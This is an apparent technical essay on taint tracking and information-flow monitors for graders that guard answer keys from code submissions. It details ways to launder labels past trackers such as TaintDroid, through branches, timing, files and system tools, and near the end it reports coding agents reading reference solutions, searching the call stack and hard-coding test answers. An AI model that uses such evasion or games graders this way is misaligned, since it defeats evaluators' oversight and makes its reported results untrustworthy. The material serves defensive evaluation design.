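A 15-byte value has 15 × 8 = 120 bits, so N is 2¹²⁰.

| Alternatives per branch | Most bits per branch | Branches needed for 15 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 120 |
| 16 | 4 | 30 |
| 256 | 8 | 15 |

To convey the whole value in one branch, a program would need about 1.3 × 10³⁶ alternatives, which is infeasible, but a loop that runs 120 times is trivial. Fewer branches are enough if some values cannot occur. A 15-digit serial number stored as text also takes up 15 bytes, but each byte has only ten possible values. The number therefore contains 15 × log₂ 10, or about 49.8 bits, and 50 two-way branches can convey it. The prime count needs only 16, because log₂ 50,001 is about 15.6.

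These figures are upper limits, and most branches convey far less. If all 50,001 possible values of the stored count are equally likely, and a program tests whether the count equals one guess, the answer will nearly always be no, which rules out only one value. On average, such a test conveys about 0.0003 bits.

### Covert channels

Control dependence and implicit flow both end with a value in a variable, where a better tracker could in principle put a label. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered how to run a program on private data without letting it pass the data on, and some of the routes he was concerned with do not involve variables at all. These are *covert channels*. Denning's example is a process's effect on the load of the system, and Denning and Denning describe such channels as flows outside the system's storage objects. (Cavallaro and colleagues use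 the term more loosely, to include implicit flows.)

If a program takes longer for some secrets than for others, anyone who can time it learns something about the secret. A reading from the system clock carries no label, because the clock is not a source and no propagation rule connects it to the work that slowed the program. Making the clock a source would not solve the problem, since every program that measures time would then carry the label, whether or not it had read the secret.

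Lampson pointed out that the data rate of such a channel may be very low. But a channel carrying one bit per second would still convey the 15-byte value in two minutes, and a yes-or-no answer in one second.

He also wrote that total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program, would be sufficient for confinement. He assumed that the program must also be memoryless, or unable to keep information from one call to the next. But he judged total isolation impractical, because even innocuous-looking calls to the operating system can leak information. An evaluator can come closer to memorylessness by running each submission in a fresh sandbox. Operating system calls are harder to remove, because a submission needs them to read its input and return its answer.

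The proofs about monitors do not cover covert channels. Denning excludes them from her model, and Russo and Sabelfeld explicitly ignore them, so even a monitor that satisfied the soundness condition would guarantee nothing about timing.

### Why small channels did not matter in trusted software

Designers of early taint trackers knew about these gaps. Cavallaro and colleagues explain that researchers ignored them in trusted software because the gaps seemed to carry too little information to pose a serious threat, and an attacker who controlled only the data could not make them carry more.

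This was reasonable for the worms that TaintCheck was built to stop. A two-way branch in the server's own code would let hostile input select only between two outcomes the server's programmer had written, whereas an explicit flow to the jump address let the attacker choose where the program went next.

The argument is weaker for secrets, even when nobody intends a leak. A routine can convert text into numbers by checking each character against the ten digits and assigning the matching constant. When it converts the stored text "5133", it performs four ten-way branches, which together can convey any four-digit number. If the tracking rule covers only explicit flows, the result is complete and correct but has no label. This is laundering in the sense that the label is gone, but the code is an ordinary way to read a number, so its author's intentions can't be inferred from it.

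An untrusted code author decides how many times the program repeats a branch, so the capacity of a single branch doesn't limit the total leak. On Volpano's panel, Catherine Meadows said that the standard model for cryptographic protocols assumes whoever holds a secret can be trusted, while the information-flow model assumes the holder can't be, so the system must prevent leaks. A submission that can read the answer key is an untrusted holder, and malware researchers have tested how working trackers perform when the holder is hostile.

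## What malware researchers showed against a working tracker

A bot is a program that takes over a computer and carries out commands from a remote operator. In 2007 Stinson and Mitchell proposed catching bots by checking whether data received over the network controls a sensitive action, for example by naming the file a program opens. Their detector matched data by content, so a bot could evade it by re-encoding its commands, but they expected a conventional taint tracker to provide thorough coverage. Cavallaro and colleagues argued that it would not if the bot's author knew about the tracker.

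### The argument from control of the code

Channels too small to matter in trusted software become a threat when a malware author can add and repeat them at will. This takes little skill. According to Cavallaro and colleagues, an author could insert the channels by hand or have a simple tool rewrite the program.

The defender can respond by labelling the program counter when a branch depends on labelled data, so that values set inside the branch are labelled too. But benign programs also branch on what they download. Cavallaro and colleagues give the example of a weather or stock-ticker applet that fetches data and picks a file name according to whether it received text or a picture. The file name depends on network data through that branch, as a bot's might, so the stricter detector reports the applet as a bot. A program that checks whether a download is well formed before opening a file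 causes the same false alarm.

Developers of trusted software can handle these alarms by annotating the code to mark particular flows as acceptable. A defender can't trust annotations from the author of a suspected bot, and very few users could write their own, especially for a program they have only as machine code.

The malware author can also switch to implicit flows. To follow these, the tracker must work out what the skipped branches would have changed. In machine code, that means finding every memory location the skipped instructions might have written to. This is hard because the program computes many addresses only as it runs, and the code doesn't record the types and sizes of its variables. Malicious code may also break the usual conventions for using memory and registers. Cavallaro and colleagues therefore thought it unlikely that anyone could track implicit flows accurately in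 most untrusted software of the time.

The defender can still treat everything an untrusted program writes as untrustworthy, and as secret once the program has read any secret. No channel inside the program can get around this rule. But tracking individual values then adds nothing, because a single label for the whole process would give the same verdicts. The tracker also can no longer distinguish bots from other programs, since it would flag every program that communicates over the network.

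Marceau, a malware analyst at the French security company CERT-LEXSI, ran into the same trade-off in practice. *Data tainting for malware analysis* (2009) describes how he labelled the malware itself to recover its configuration file. Strict propagation rules could lose the labels when the malware decrypted or disguised its data, while permissive rules spread them so widely that the file was hidden among false positives. He typically started with between 15 kilobytes and 1 megabyte of labelled data, and judged that following branches as well would label far too much. His experience supports the argument made by Cavallaro and colleagues, but it isn't an independent measurement, because he reports no error rates and had read their earlier report.

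### How far the argument applies to graders

Two steps of the argument depend on the setting. One is that skipped branches are hard to analyse. This is partly because the analysis is done on machine code, but an evaluator usually has a submission's source code. Having the source makes it easier to get a cautious estimate of what a skipped branch could change, although the problem remains undecidable.

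The argument's final step depends on honest programs needing to read the marked data, as a weather applet needs to read from the network. An honest submission running in its own process never needs the answer key, so the coarse rule that would ruin a bot detector works quite well for it. If the submission and the scorer share a process, the argument applies in full.

A submission that shares a process with other code also creates problems that no propagation rule for the submission's own code can fix. Cavallaro and colleagues looked at browser plug-ins, which run in the same memory as the browser. In a demonstration on Lynx, a text-only browser, they altered the unlabelled record of which website a cookie belonged to, so that the browser itself would send the cookie to the wrong site. A detector that checked whether the plug-in handled secret data would find nothing, because the plug-in never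 read the cookie.

They also tested whether labels stay correct when two threads of a program run at the same time. Many trackers update a value and its label in two separate steps, and another thread can change the value in between, so a tracker can lose a label even when its rules are right. On a four-core machine, a small synthetic test program had a 60% to 80% chance, varying across runs, of opening a file while the tracker still marked the attacker's file name as safe. A tracker built into an emulator can avoid the problem by making both updates at once.

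Cavallaro and colleagues suggested two alternatives to labelling everything. One was to measure how many bits a program leaks and tolerate very small amounts. The other was to combine tracking with strict limits on memory access. Tolerating small leaks would be a bad rule for an answer key, because an answer may be only a few bits long.

Later work suggests that a tracker can follow more than explicit flows and still be selective about what it labels. Inayoshi (2024), in *A Study on Taint Analysis with Runtime Data for Tracking Information Flows*, reports a tracker that also compares values as the program runs. It followed more of the known laundering techniques than TaintDroid did, and raised fewer false alarms than an earlier countermeasure. Landon Cox and Peter Gilbert, two of TaintDroid's developers, returned to implicit flows with colleagues in *SpanDex*, but only for passwords. Neither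 result gives a general guarantee against an author who controls the code.

### The ScrubDroid experiment

Cavallaro and colleagues argued mostly from short examples. A few years later, Sarwar, Mehani and colleagues tested the idea on TaintDroid in *On the Effectiveness of Dynamic Taint Analysis for Protecting against Private Information*. By then other researchers had built tools on TaintDroid that blocked leaks instead of only warning about them, so a missed label could let private data leave the phone.

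The researchers wrote an Android application called ScrubDroid and ran it on TaintDroid versions for Android 2.3 to 4.1.1, using both an emulator and real phones. They imagined a developer who wants to collect private data from a user who installs the application willingly but runs it under TaintDroid. The developer tries only to remove the taint label from data between TaintDroid's sources and sinks, and leaves the sources and sinks themselves alone.

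With each technique, ScrubDroid queried the phone for a harmless piece of information, then its 15-digit serial number (the IMEI), then another harmless piece, and sent each result to a server. TaintDroid should have raised an alert only for the serial number. A technique succeeded if the serial number reached the server without an alert. The third query checked whether handling the serial number had left behind a label that wrongly marked harmless data.

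Sarwar and colleagues also ran controls that made no attempt to remove the label. Without these controls, a missing alert could have meant that the tracker was switched off or badly installed.

| How ScrubDroid passed the data on | First harmless item | Serial number | Second harmless item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent directly | No alert | Alert | No alert |
| Through a file, overwriting it each time | No alert | Alert | No alert |
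| Through a file, adding to it each time | No alert | Alert | False alert |
| 11 laundering techniques, both TaintDroid versions | No alert | Missed | No alert |
| Direct memory buffer, release version | No alert | Missed | No alert |
| Direct memory buffer, later revision | No alert | Alert | False alert |

TaintDroid caught all three controls, but its October 2012 release missed all 12 laundering techniques. A later revision caught one, which used a *direct buffer*, a block of memory that an Android program can read and write outside the interpreter's ordinary variables. But once the serial number had passed through the buffer, the revised tracker also flagged the harmless item that followed. The file control with added data produced the same kind of false alarm, because TaintDroid keeps one label for a whole file.

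Sarwar and colleagues showed that TaintDroid's weaknesses could be exploited on a working system, with what they describe as only a few lines of code for each technique. They chose the techniques because they expected them to work, and several relied on weaknesses that TaintDroid's developers had already acknowledged. Missing 12 out of 12 therefore doesn't mean that TaintDroid would miss every hostile application.

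### What laundering cost in time

If laundering were very slow, an evaluator could prevent much of it with a time limit. Sarwar and colleagues therefore timed each technique 50 to 200 times. Sending the serial number directly took about 3.5 milliseconds on average. The fastest technique based on control flow took 9.6 milliseconds, and the one based on timing took just over a second.

The extra 6 milliseconds would be very hard to notice. Writing the number to an ordinary file and reading it back, which TaintDroid tracked correctly, took 48 milliseconds, five times as long as the fastest control-flow technique. Running time is therefore weak evidence of whether a program is laundering data.

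Sarwar and colleagues also tried a larger secret, a five-second sound recording of about 11 kilobytes. Many files of expected answers are no larger. Sending the recording directly took 0.36 seconds, and the fastest laundering technique took 0.80 seconds. They didn't try the timing technique, which would have needed almost 13 minutes at the rate measured for the serial number. A strict time limit could therefore restrict a timing channel while leaving the control-flow techniques almost unaffected.

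### The tracking assumptions that failed

Sarwar and colleagues sorted their techniques into control dependence, misuse of trusted system code, and side channels. Sorting them by the assumption that failed is more useful for assessing a different tracker, and it moves a few of the side channels into other groups.

| Where the information went | Assumption that failed | Techniques | Time for the serial number |
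|---|---|---|---|
| Through branches, lookup tables or exceptions | A result depends on a value only if the program assigns it or computes with it | 3 | 9.6 to 53 milliseconds |
| Out through files, system tools, screen images or raw memory, and back in | Data that leaves the tracked part of the system comes back with its label | 5 | 4 to 312 milliseconds |
| Into timing or metadata | Only the contents of a variable, message or file carry information | 4 | 13 milliseconds to 1.04 seconds |

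In the control-flow group, the program rebuilt the secret from constants or counters that had never carried a label. TaintDroid follows assignments and calculations, and none of these connected the secret to the copy.

The techniques that sent data out and back relied on parts of Android that TaintDroid didn't monitor. More than 40 of the system programs in Android 4.1.1 could return a value to the application without its label, and none of them required special permissions.

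The techniques in the last group conveyed the secret through the length of a file, the size setting of some on-screen text, or the time an operation took, rather than through the contents that TaintDroid labelled.

### Flaws of principle and gaps in one tracker

A developer can repair some of these failures without changing how taint tracking works. The clearest case is the direct buffer, which Enck and colleagues had listed as a limitation of their implementation because Android stored the buffer's data in a form that TaintDroid couldn't inspect. TaintDroid already recorded when an application used one, which they had rarely seen happen. The later revision added the missing tracking. Its false alert came from labelling too much data at once. Labelling each byte of memory separately could have prevented this, but Sarwar and colleagues considered that impractical.

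The text setting was a similar gap. The application stored the secret there and then read it back, so a rule for that setting could have preserved the label. A tracker that covered the whole operating system, not only the interpreter, could in principle also prevent the losses through system programs. Sarwar and colleagues expected this to take a lot of development work, and they pointed out that blocking the programs would stop many phone applications from working. Most graders can block other programs more easily, since a submission that counts primes has no reason to run them.

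A tracker that follows only explicit flows cannot catch the control-flow techniques, even with more rules for copying or arithmetic, because the copy never receives the value through either. Labeling file sizes would not have caught the use of file length in ScrubDroid, because the length depended on the secret only through the program's branches, so the tracker would have had no label to attach. Timing is harder still to track, because the information isn't in any variable while it is being transmitted.

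Enck and colleagues also note that TaintDroid can't recognise data that leaves the phone and comes back in a network reply. ScrubDroid didn't test this limit. A grader that blocks network access avoids the problem.

Sarwar and colleagues believed that most of their techniques would work against dynamic taint tracking in general, apart from the details of the side channels. This is very likely true of the control-flow techniques. Shar, for example, doesn't follow implicit flows either. It is less certain for techniques that relied on Android's clipboard or screen, and an evaluator would have to look for equivalent gaps in their own sandbox.

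*Android Implicit Information Flow Demystified*, by You, Liang and colleagues, also supports the finding about control flow. The researchers examined the instruction set that Android applications used and found 54 instructions that could make a program's next step depend on a secret. Besides ordinary branches, these included instructions that can fail with an error and calls where the data determines which version of a function runs. A tracker that added rules only for if-statements would therefore miss many of the ways a secret can affect control flow.

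The researchers built nine examples and put each into a real application that leaked the user's phone number. All nine got the number past TaintDroid, each in less than a tenth of a second. The two studies came from different teams using different code, but both tested TaintDroid, so together they are much better evidence about that tracker than about taint trackers in general.

### How common it was, and what it suggests about intent

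Neither experiment measured how often real malware launders data. In both, researchers wrote the evasive code themselves, knowing how TaintDroid worked. According to You and colleagues, most existing Android malware stole data through explicit flows, which TaintDroid could follow.

They did find two exceptions when they examined a public collection of Android malware by hand. DroidKungFu3 used branches to encode the serial number of the victim's SIM card before sending it, and AnserverBot did something similar with the phone's serial number. These two samples show that such code existed outside the laboratory, but not how common it was. You and colleagues also left the motive open, writing that the malware's authors had done this "either inadvertently or by design". An author may encode a number only to make it harder to read in the network traffic, but the encoding removes the taint label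 whatever the reason.

This uncertainty matters for the reply by Enck and colleagues that using implicit flows to avoid a tracker is itself a sign of malicious intent. On this view, laundering removes the label but leaves the code that removed it, which somebody could find and use as evidence.

The reply is right about code that has no other plausible purpose. A program that already has a number rarely needs to draw it on the screen and read it back from the image. Unusual steps like these are good reason to inspect the code more closely, even if the tracker found no label on the result.

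The inference of intent is much weaker for branches. Saying that code branches "to avoid" tracking assumes the intent that the code is supposed to reveal. The weather applet branches on downloaded data for an ordinary reason, and so does a routine that converts text into a number one digit at a time. Inayoshi points out that developers could also use automatic tools to add anti-tracking code that protects their applications from analysis. Such a developer intends to defeat the tracker but may not be stealing anything.

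To avoid suspicion, an author can also choose code that looks ordinary. Cavallaro and colleagues expected malware authors, who value stealth, to do this. They described how an author could hide the trigger for malicious behaviour behind what looks like a common programming error. The author would know which input sets it off, but an analyst might have to try more inputs than is feasible to find it.

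Branches on data from the answer key are weak evidence of intent by themselves. They are much stronger evidence if the submission had no legitimate reason to read the key, or if they only reproduce a value that the program already holds. A grader with the source code can check both conditions, which malware analysts often could not do.

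## Stricter tracking and the false alarms it brings

TaintDroid missed the laundered serial numbers because it followed only explicit flows and covered only part of the phone. A designer can make a tracker stricter by labelling more data, stopping more programs or forbidding more kinds of code. These measures also cause false alarms, mainly when a submission shares a process with the answer key.

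### Labelling the program counter

Fenton's idea of labelling the program counter later appeared in trackers for ordinary software. *Dytan* (2007), by Clause, Li and Orso, describes a framework for tracking data in compiled programs. Its users could choose whether labels spread only through computations on the data or also through branches that depended on the data. The stricter setting covers control dependence but not implicit flow or timing.

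To apply this rule, a tracker must determine where each branch ends. It usually picks the first instruction that the program must reach whichever way the branch goes, called the *immediate post-dominator*. For a simple if-statement, that is the line after the whole statement. If one side of the branch stops the program, there may be no such instruction before the program's end, and everything from the branch to the end then counts as part of the branch.

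An ordinary input check can therefore label a whole run. Suppose the evaluator's test harness loads a record into the process where the submission will run. The record's expected output has the label KEY, and its input has no label. Before calling the submission, the harness checks that the expected output is not empty. If it is empty, the harness could print a warning or stop.

| Statement | Label if the check only warns | Label if the check stops the program |
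|---|---|---|
| Check that the expected output is not empty | KEY on the program counter, removed after the check | KEY on the program counter, which stays |
| limit = number(input) | none | KEY |
| count = count_primes(limit) | none | KEY |
| submit(count) | clean verdict | false alarm |

In the right-hand column, the program reaches the later lines only because the expected output was not empty, so those lines depend on it. But they reveal at most one bit, whether the output was empty, and that tells you almost nothing if every record contains an answer. The honest program submits 5,133 whatever the stored answer is, so it satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference, but it still sets off the alarm.

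The evaluator can prevent this by checking the record before labelling it, or by clearing the program counter's label when the harness calls the submission. This annotation can be trusted, unlike a malware author's, because the evaluator wrote the harness. A similar check inside the submission is harder to exempt, since somebody would have to decide that it was harmless.

*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) measured how far labels spread in 56 programs, each with a known security problem. The measure was the share of assignments that stored a labelled value. The amount of labelled data grew steadily during most runs, and following branches as well as explicit flows increased the spread by over 40%. Ignoring branches cut the work of tracking by a factor of 2.5.

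Explicit flows were enough to reveal the security problem in most of the programs. The exceptions were among ten programs written for web browsers, which collected private information such as the fonts on a user's computer or the links the user had visited. To catch those exceptions, the tracker also had to follow control dependence. Zhang and colleagues cite the study as a reason to leave implicit flows out of Shar, and it does support that choice for the flaws Shar looks for, where hostile input reaches a dangerous function. It gives much weaker support for ignoring implicit flows when the tracker is protecting an answer key, because the browser programs are the closest match to a suspect submission. In both cases the data is secret and the program's author may be the one taking it.

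### Following only selected branches

A tracker could avoid much of this spread by following only the branches that carry a lot of information. Kang, McCamant, Poosankam and Song took this approach in *DTA++* (2011). They looked for routines that convert data from one form to another while preserving most of its content, because losing a label there does the most damage.

To find them, one can ask how many inputs would have sent the program down the same path. Suppose the labelled text is one of 10,000 equally likely four-digit strings. If n of them lead to the observed path, the path reveals

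log₂(10,000 / n) bits.

A routine that matches all four characters against the ten digits takes a different path for each of the 10,000 possible strings, so the path identifies the string and reveals about 13.3 bits. A check that the text is not empty has the same outcome for every string, so it reveals nothing. A tracker that follows branches only in the digit-matching routine would keep the label on the converted number without labelling everything after the empty-text check.

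Kang and colleagues used recorded runs to diagnose such routines, then added propagation rules for the branches where labels were lost. In eight Windows applications, including Microsoft Word, a few branches caused the losses, and propagating labels through them caused little overtainting.

These were trusted programs, not written to evade a tracker. A grader receives a new program with every submission, so it would have to repeat the diagnosis each time, using runs that reach the relevant code. A hostile author also has no reason to confine the information to a few recognisable routines. The added rules still label nothing in a branch that the program skips. DTA++ seems best suited to accidental losses of taint, particularly in shared library code, where an evaluator could diagnose a loss once and reuse the diagnosis for many submissions.

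### Stopping the program before a label can go missing

Austin and Flanagan's *no-sensitive-upgrade* rule, proposed in 2009, handles implicit flow without examining skipped branches. It stops a program that tries to change an unlabelled variable inside a branch that depends on labelled data. Their later *permissive upgrade* rule allows the change but marks the variable as partially leaked, and stops the program if it later uses that variable outside the branch.

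Staicu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a short program that reads a labelled location, here 15:

1. if location is between 10 and 20 then y := "Home"
2. z := "You are at " + y

The program sends nothing anywhere, so it is secure.

| Rule | Effect at line 1 | Effect at line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit flows only | y stays unlabelled | z stays unlabelled |
| Program counter labelled | y receives the label | z receives the label |
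| No-sensitive-upgrade | the monitor stops the program | not reached |
| Permissive upgrade | the monitor marks y as partially leaked | the monitor stops the program |

The two strict rules stop this run to prevent an implicit flow in another run, where the location is 30 and y keeps its old value without a label. An observer then never receives two different values of y, although the stop itself may reveal something, and information can still leak through timing.

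A developer can keep the monitor from stopping harmless programs by adding an *upgrade statement*, which labels y whether or not the program takes the branch. Staicu and colleagues inserted these statements automatically. They ran each program's tests under the permissive rule, added a statement wherever the monitor stopped the program, and repeated this until the tests ran without a stop. By their count, the permissive rule would have stopped 16 of the 56 programs without these statements, including six of the ten browser programs. One program needed 28 statements.

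Tracking implicit flow brought little benefit. Only five programs showed any under test, and tracking it revealed no security problem that control dependence had missed. But a test can show implicit flow only if it exercises the relevant branches. In five of the ten browser programs, the tests never took any labelled branch both ways, so the result is weakest for browser programs, where a grader would find it most useful.

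An evaluator can accept upgrade statements even from an untrusted author, because they only add labels. The author gains nothing by leaving one out, because the monitor then stops the program. A stopped run could come from an attempted leak or from an honest branch on data that the harness had labeled, so withholding the score is easier to justify than recording the run as cheating.

### The 36.7-fold overhead

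Zhang and colleagues cite a 36.7-fold overhead as an argument against tracking implicit flows. They attribute that figure to the tracker that Kanyal and Sarangi built into the Chromium browser and describe in *PanoptiChrome* (2024).

The copy of *PanoptiChrome* on Sarangi's website covers the tracker's design and a survey of popular websites, but contains neither the figure nor any other measurement of overhead. In the same passage, Zhang and colleagues cite *Dynamic Security Analysis of JavaScript* (Calzavara, Casarin and Focardi, 2025), which compares existing tools and measures how much they slow programs down. The 36.7 may come from that comparison, but this is a guess. Without knowing the workload and baseline behind the figure, an evaluator shouldn't use it to estimate a tracker's overhead. A slowdown for the whole tracker also wouldn't show how much of it was due to implicit flows.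 The factor of 2.5 that Staicu and colleagues found is more useful for that purpose, although it measures tracking work and not running time.

To save work, PanoptiChrome builds a graph for a function only after the function has used a labelled source. The graph records which values can affect others, through either assignments or conditions. The tracker spreads labels through the graph when the function calls a sink or returns after creating an object. Because the graph comes from the source code, it can include branches that the program skipped. But it covers only one function at a time and ignores the order of statements, so the tracker could label a variable based on a dependence that a later assignment had removed.

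Calzavara and colleagues also found that most of the tools they tested could not handle scripts from the modern web, and that many changed what a script did when they should not have. Slowdown figures don't capture these faults. In grading, faults like these could make a correct submission fail its tests.

### Tracking the whole system

Stricter rules for branches don't help when a value leaves the tracked program through a file or system utility and comes back unlabelled. A *whole-system tracker* can keep a label on data that passes through another program, because it follows data through the operating system and every program running on it, usually by running them all inside an emulator.

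Control dependence, implicit flow and timing remain problems for a broader tracker. It also has to handle more kinds of code, each of which can lose labels in its own way. When Zhang and colleagues moved Shar into Chromium, it passed 21 of 22 tests for hostile scripts reaching a web page. It failed the other because the browser copied messages between windows along a route that Shar did not track. An evaluator who moves from a single interpreter to an entire machine should expect more of these gaps and will need tests to find them.

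A whole-system tracker is also usually much slower than TaintDroid, because it follows individual machine instructions instead of tracking data inside the interpreter. Machine-level tracking also lacks information about the program's data structures. Unless somebody supplies that information, the emulator handles a test record as a stretch of memory, with no separate fields for the input and the expected output.

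Maintenance can take a lot of work too. According to Kanyal and Sarangi, Chromium has about 40 million lines of code and its JavaScript engine has 3 million. The closest earlier tracker, Mystique, worked with version 57 of the browser. By version 117, Chromium's developers had replaced the way the interpreter handled intermediate values and overhauled its memory management, so the old design no longer fitted. Kanyal and Sarangi confined their own changes to the interpreter to make updates easier, adding roughly 7,000 lines.

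Most graders can block the programs and files that a submission doesn't need, so whole-system tracking makes more sense for tasks that require many programs to exchange data, such as building and testing a large project.

### Searching the code for laundering

Another countermeasure is to look for code that removes labels. A static check could report a conversion that passes data through an image for no evident reason, or a loop that branches on labelled data and assigns only constants. Such a check can expose implicit flows that a run-time tracker cannot label, because the source code includes the branches the program did not take.

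The check finds only the patterns its designer anticipated, and ordinary number parsing matches one of them. If that pattern were narrowed to exclude number parsing, a hostile author could disguise code as number parsing to avoid detection, so the check is most useful for choosing which code humans should review.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a run-time version for future work. The tracker would record when a labelled value decided a branch, and a separate analysis would check whether the paths beyond that branch could reach a sink. The record alone could be useful to a grader. If an honest submission has no reason to examine the answer key, any branch in its code that depends on KEY deserves attention, and the tracker can report it while the label is still present. The evaluator would have to exclude branches in the harness.

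### HealGuard

An evaluator could also restrict the programming language, so that code too difficult to analyse never runs. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) introduces HealGuard, which does this for code written by a language model, although it protects running software and was not designed to detect cheating. HealGuard is built for programs that call a model when they are about to crash. The model writes a few lines that repair the program's variables, and the program continues.

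Such a repair can get past the error but do damage later. In one example, a model repaired the Pillow image library by turning on a setting that accepts truncated images. The program continued, but the setting also made Pillow skip some later checks on images. HealGuard therefore treats whatever the repair changed as untrusted and tries to keep it away from operations that developers choose to protect.

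The sources after a repair are the locations in

Δ = {x : value of x before ≠ value of x after} ∪ W,

where W contains every location the repair wrote to. Including W means that a write counts even if it happened to leave the value unchanged. Each protected operation has a *key input*, such as the path given to a command that deletes a file, and this input is the sink. The policy holds if no key input carries a label from a repair.

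HealGuard's design has three stages:

- **A restricted language.** Repairs must use HealCore, a subset of Python that bars code assembled at run time, access to the interpreter's internals, and the definition of new functions or classes. It permits imports only from an approved list. A check of the syntax rejects anything else before it runs.
- **Static analysis.** A tool called CodeQL looks for a path from the changed values to a protected operation. If it finds one, HealGuard rejects the repair and restores the original error. If it finds none and the analysis is complete, the program continues. Otherwise the verdict is *unknown*.
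- **Run-time checks.** After an unknown verdict, a wrapper around each protected operation inspects the key input. Unless the wrapper can establish that the input is an independent constant, it assumes that the input depends on the repair and blocks the operation.

The last rule explains both HealGuard's high detection rate and its false alarms. In a case that Tan and colleagues describe, a repair created a text value, an external function transformed it, and the program was about to store the result in a system setting. CodeQL could not analyze the external function, so the wrapper could not rule out that the result depended on the original text, and it blocked the operation. The result did depend on that text, but the wrapper would also have blocked the operation if the function had ignored its input and returned something harmless.

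HealGuard relies on developers to declare the conditions of important security checks as sinks, rather than tracking control dependence in general. One such condition is the test that decides whether Pillow examines an image. If the repair has changed the value in that condition, HealGuard can raise an alarm there, without following everything that depends on it. This works because the developers know in advance which checks matter. A grader could use the same method to protect the setting that decides whether a hidden test runs. But it could not list in advance every branch that a submission might use to copy an answer, because the submission's author chooses those branches.

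HealCore would be too restrictive for most submissions, since a solution to a programming task usually needs functions. A looser version could allow functions and still block access to the interpreter's internals. It would probably have rejected o3's program, which searched the call stack for the answer. But Tan and colleagues warn that checking syntax does not make the permitted calls safe, and they did not test this stage.

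### How HealGuard performed

Tan and colleagues tested the detector on 684 controlled cases, half of them unsafe. They built the cases from 62 recorded repairs by adding a protected operation that either did or did not depend on the repair.

| Stage | Unsafe cases blocked | Safe cases blocked | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 177 | 12 | 93.65% |
| Run-time checks on the remaining 495 | 165 | 222 | 42.64% |
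| Both | 342 of 342 | 234 of 342 | 59.38% |

HealGuard caught every unsafe case but blocked 68.42% of the safe ones. Tan and colleagues consider this acceptable because wrongly blocking a repair only brings back the original error, while allowing an unsafe one may cause irreversible harm.

The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it appears. Tan and colleagues generated the cases from templates and call the labels provisional. Many cases share a repair, so they are not 684 independent tests. The experiment also departed from the design by applying the run-time checks to all 495 cases that static analysis had allowed, none of which had an unknown verdict. The run-time checks alone blocked the same numbers of safe and unsafe cases as the two stages together, so static analysis added no detections. The researchers applied the checks to saved records, so they did not show that HealGuard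 could stop an operation in a live program. They also did not measure how much the full system slows a program down.

Results from real repairs are more informative about false alarms. The researchers hand-labelled 265 recorded runs by one coding agent. HealGuard caught all 17 unsafe runs and raised 49 false alarms, a false positive rate of 19.8%. That rate is far below the one in the controlled cases, but only 25.76% of the alarms were correct because most runs were safe.

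The checks would also discard many repairs that appear successful. Across all the agents and models, 545 repaired programs passed their tests. Tan and colleagues report that HealGuard flagged 95 of them, or 17.4%, but that is the number each stage rejected on its own. Their results for each agent and model imply that the two stages together rejected 167, or about 31%. Nobody labelled all of these runs for safety, so the share of mistaken rejections is unknown.

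### What an alarm is worth

Half of the controlled cases were unsafe, and a grader would hope to see far fewer offenders than that. Suppose a fraction p of submissions offend, the detector catches a fraction r of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the others. The share of alarms that are correct is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The table applies HealGuard's error rates to 1,000 submissions, with r equal to 1 because HealGuard missed no unsafe case in either test. The table is only an illustration, because HealGuard detects unsafe repairs and nobody has measured its error rates on cheating.

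| Submissions that offend | Correct alarms at the controlled cases' false positive rate | Correct alarms at the recorded runs' false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 of 687 (1.5%) | 10 of 206 (4.9%) |
| 5% | 50 of 700 (7.1%) | 50 of 238 (21.0%) |
| 50% | 500 of 842 (59.4%) | 500 of 599 (83.5%) |

If 1% of submissions offend, a reviewer using the detector from the controlled cases would have to examine 687 of the 1,000 submissions to find ten offenders. Automatically penalising every alarm would punish 677 honest submissions. It is reasonable to argue that a false alarm does little harm for a crashing program, but that argument doesn't apply to a grader that deducts marks. For half of the alarms to be correct at this rate of offending, a detector that misses no offenders needs a false positive rate of about 1%.

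Static alarms also deserve more trust than run-time alarms. In the controlled cases, nearly 94% of static alarms were correct, because each rested on a path that the analysis had found. Alarms that came only from the run-time checks were correct 43% of the time. Half of all the controlled cases were unsafe, so a case with such an alarm was less likely to be unsafe than one picked at random. The gap between the two kinds of alarm was much smaller in the recorded runs, where 7 of 23 static alarms and 10 of 43 run-time alarms were correct. An evaluator should at least record whether the detector found a path from the answer key to the output or only failed to rule one out, so that a reviewer can start with the stronger evidence.

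## When the answer passes through the model and not the program

ScrubDroid had to read a phone's serial number while TaintDroid was tracking it, because its developers could not know the number before the application ran on that phone. A coding agent, a language model that opens files and runs commands as it works, can read the answer key before it writes the program, so the answer may already be in the program's text when the tracker starts.

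### An answer the program never reads

Suppose the agent in the prime-counting task can open expected.txt while it works, and the evaluator tracks only the finished program.

| Step | What happens | Label in the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent lists the files in its sandbox | tracker not running |
| 2 | The agent opens expected.txt, and "5133" enters the model's context | tracker not running |
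| 3 | The agent writes "count = 5133" into its program and submits it | tracker not running |
| 4 | The grader starts the program under the tracker | KEY on expected.txt, which the program never opens |
| 5 | The program sets count to 5133 | none, because a constant comes from no source |
| 6 | The program submits the count | clean verdict |

Better propagation rules would not change this verdict. The finished program submits 5,133 regardless of what the file contains when it runs, so it satisfies noninterference, and even a perfect monitor would not flag it. But the agent's choice of program depends on the key. Let A(k) be the program the agent writes when it can read a key containing k. The evaluator needs to know whether A(k) changes with k, and running one finished program cannot show that.

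The agent may also use the key without copying anything from it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes tasks that include a directory of reference solutions, with a notice not to explore it. In one run, the model Kimi K3 found the reference solution, wrote "JACKPOT!" in its reasoning, and planned to run the solution to get correct outputs while working out its own version. A program written this way might contain no value from the key.

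Hard-coding seems to be rare when agents can solve the task honestly. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) checked for it in programs that agents wrote for competitive programming problems with the tests in view. A model judge flagged suspicious programs, and the researchers inspected each of those by hand. They found two cases, both from GPT-5.5 on the same problem. The model had worked out a nearly correct rule, found that one visible test contradicted it, and added an exception for that test. The judge was given only the problem and the final code, so it could have missed subtler cases. Hard-coding was more common in Gomez's study, where the checkers were faulty, which suggests that agents resort to it when an honest solution fails the tests.

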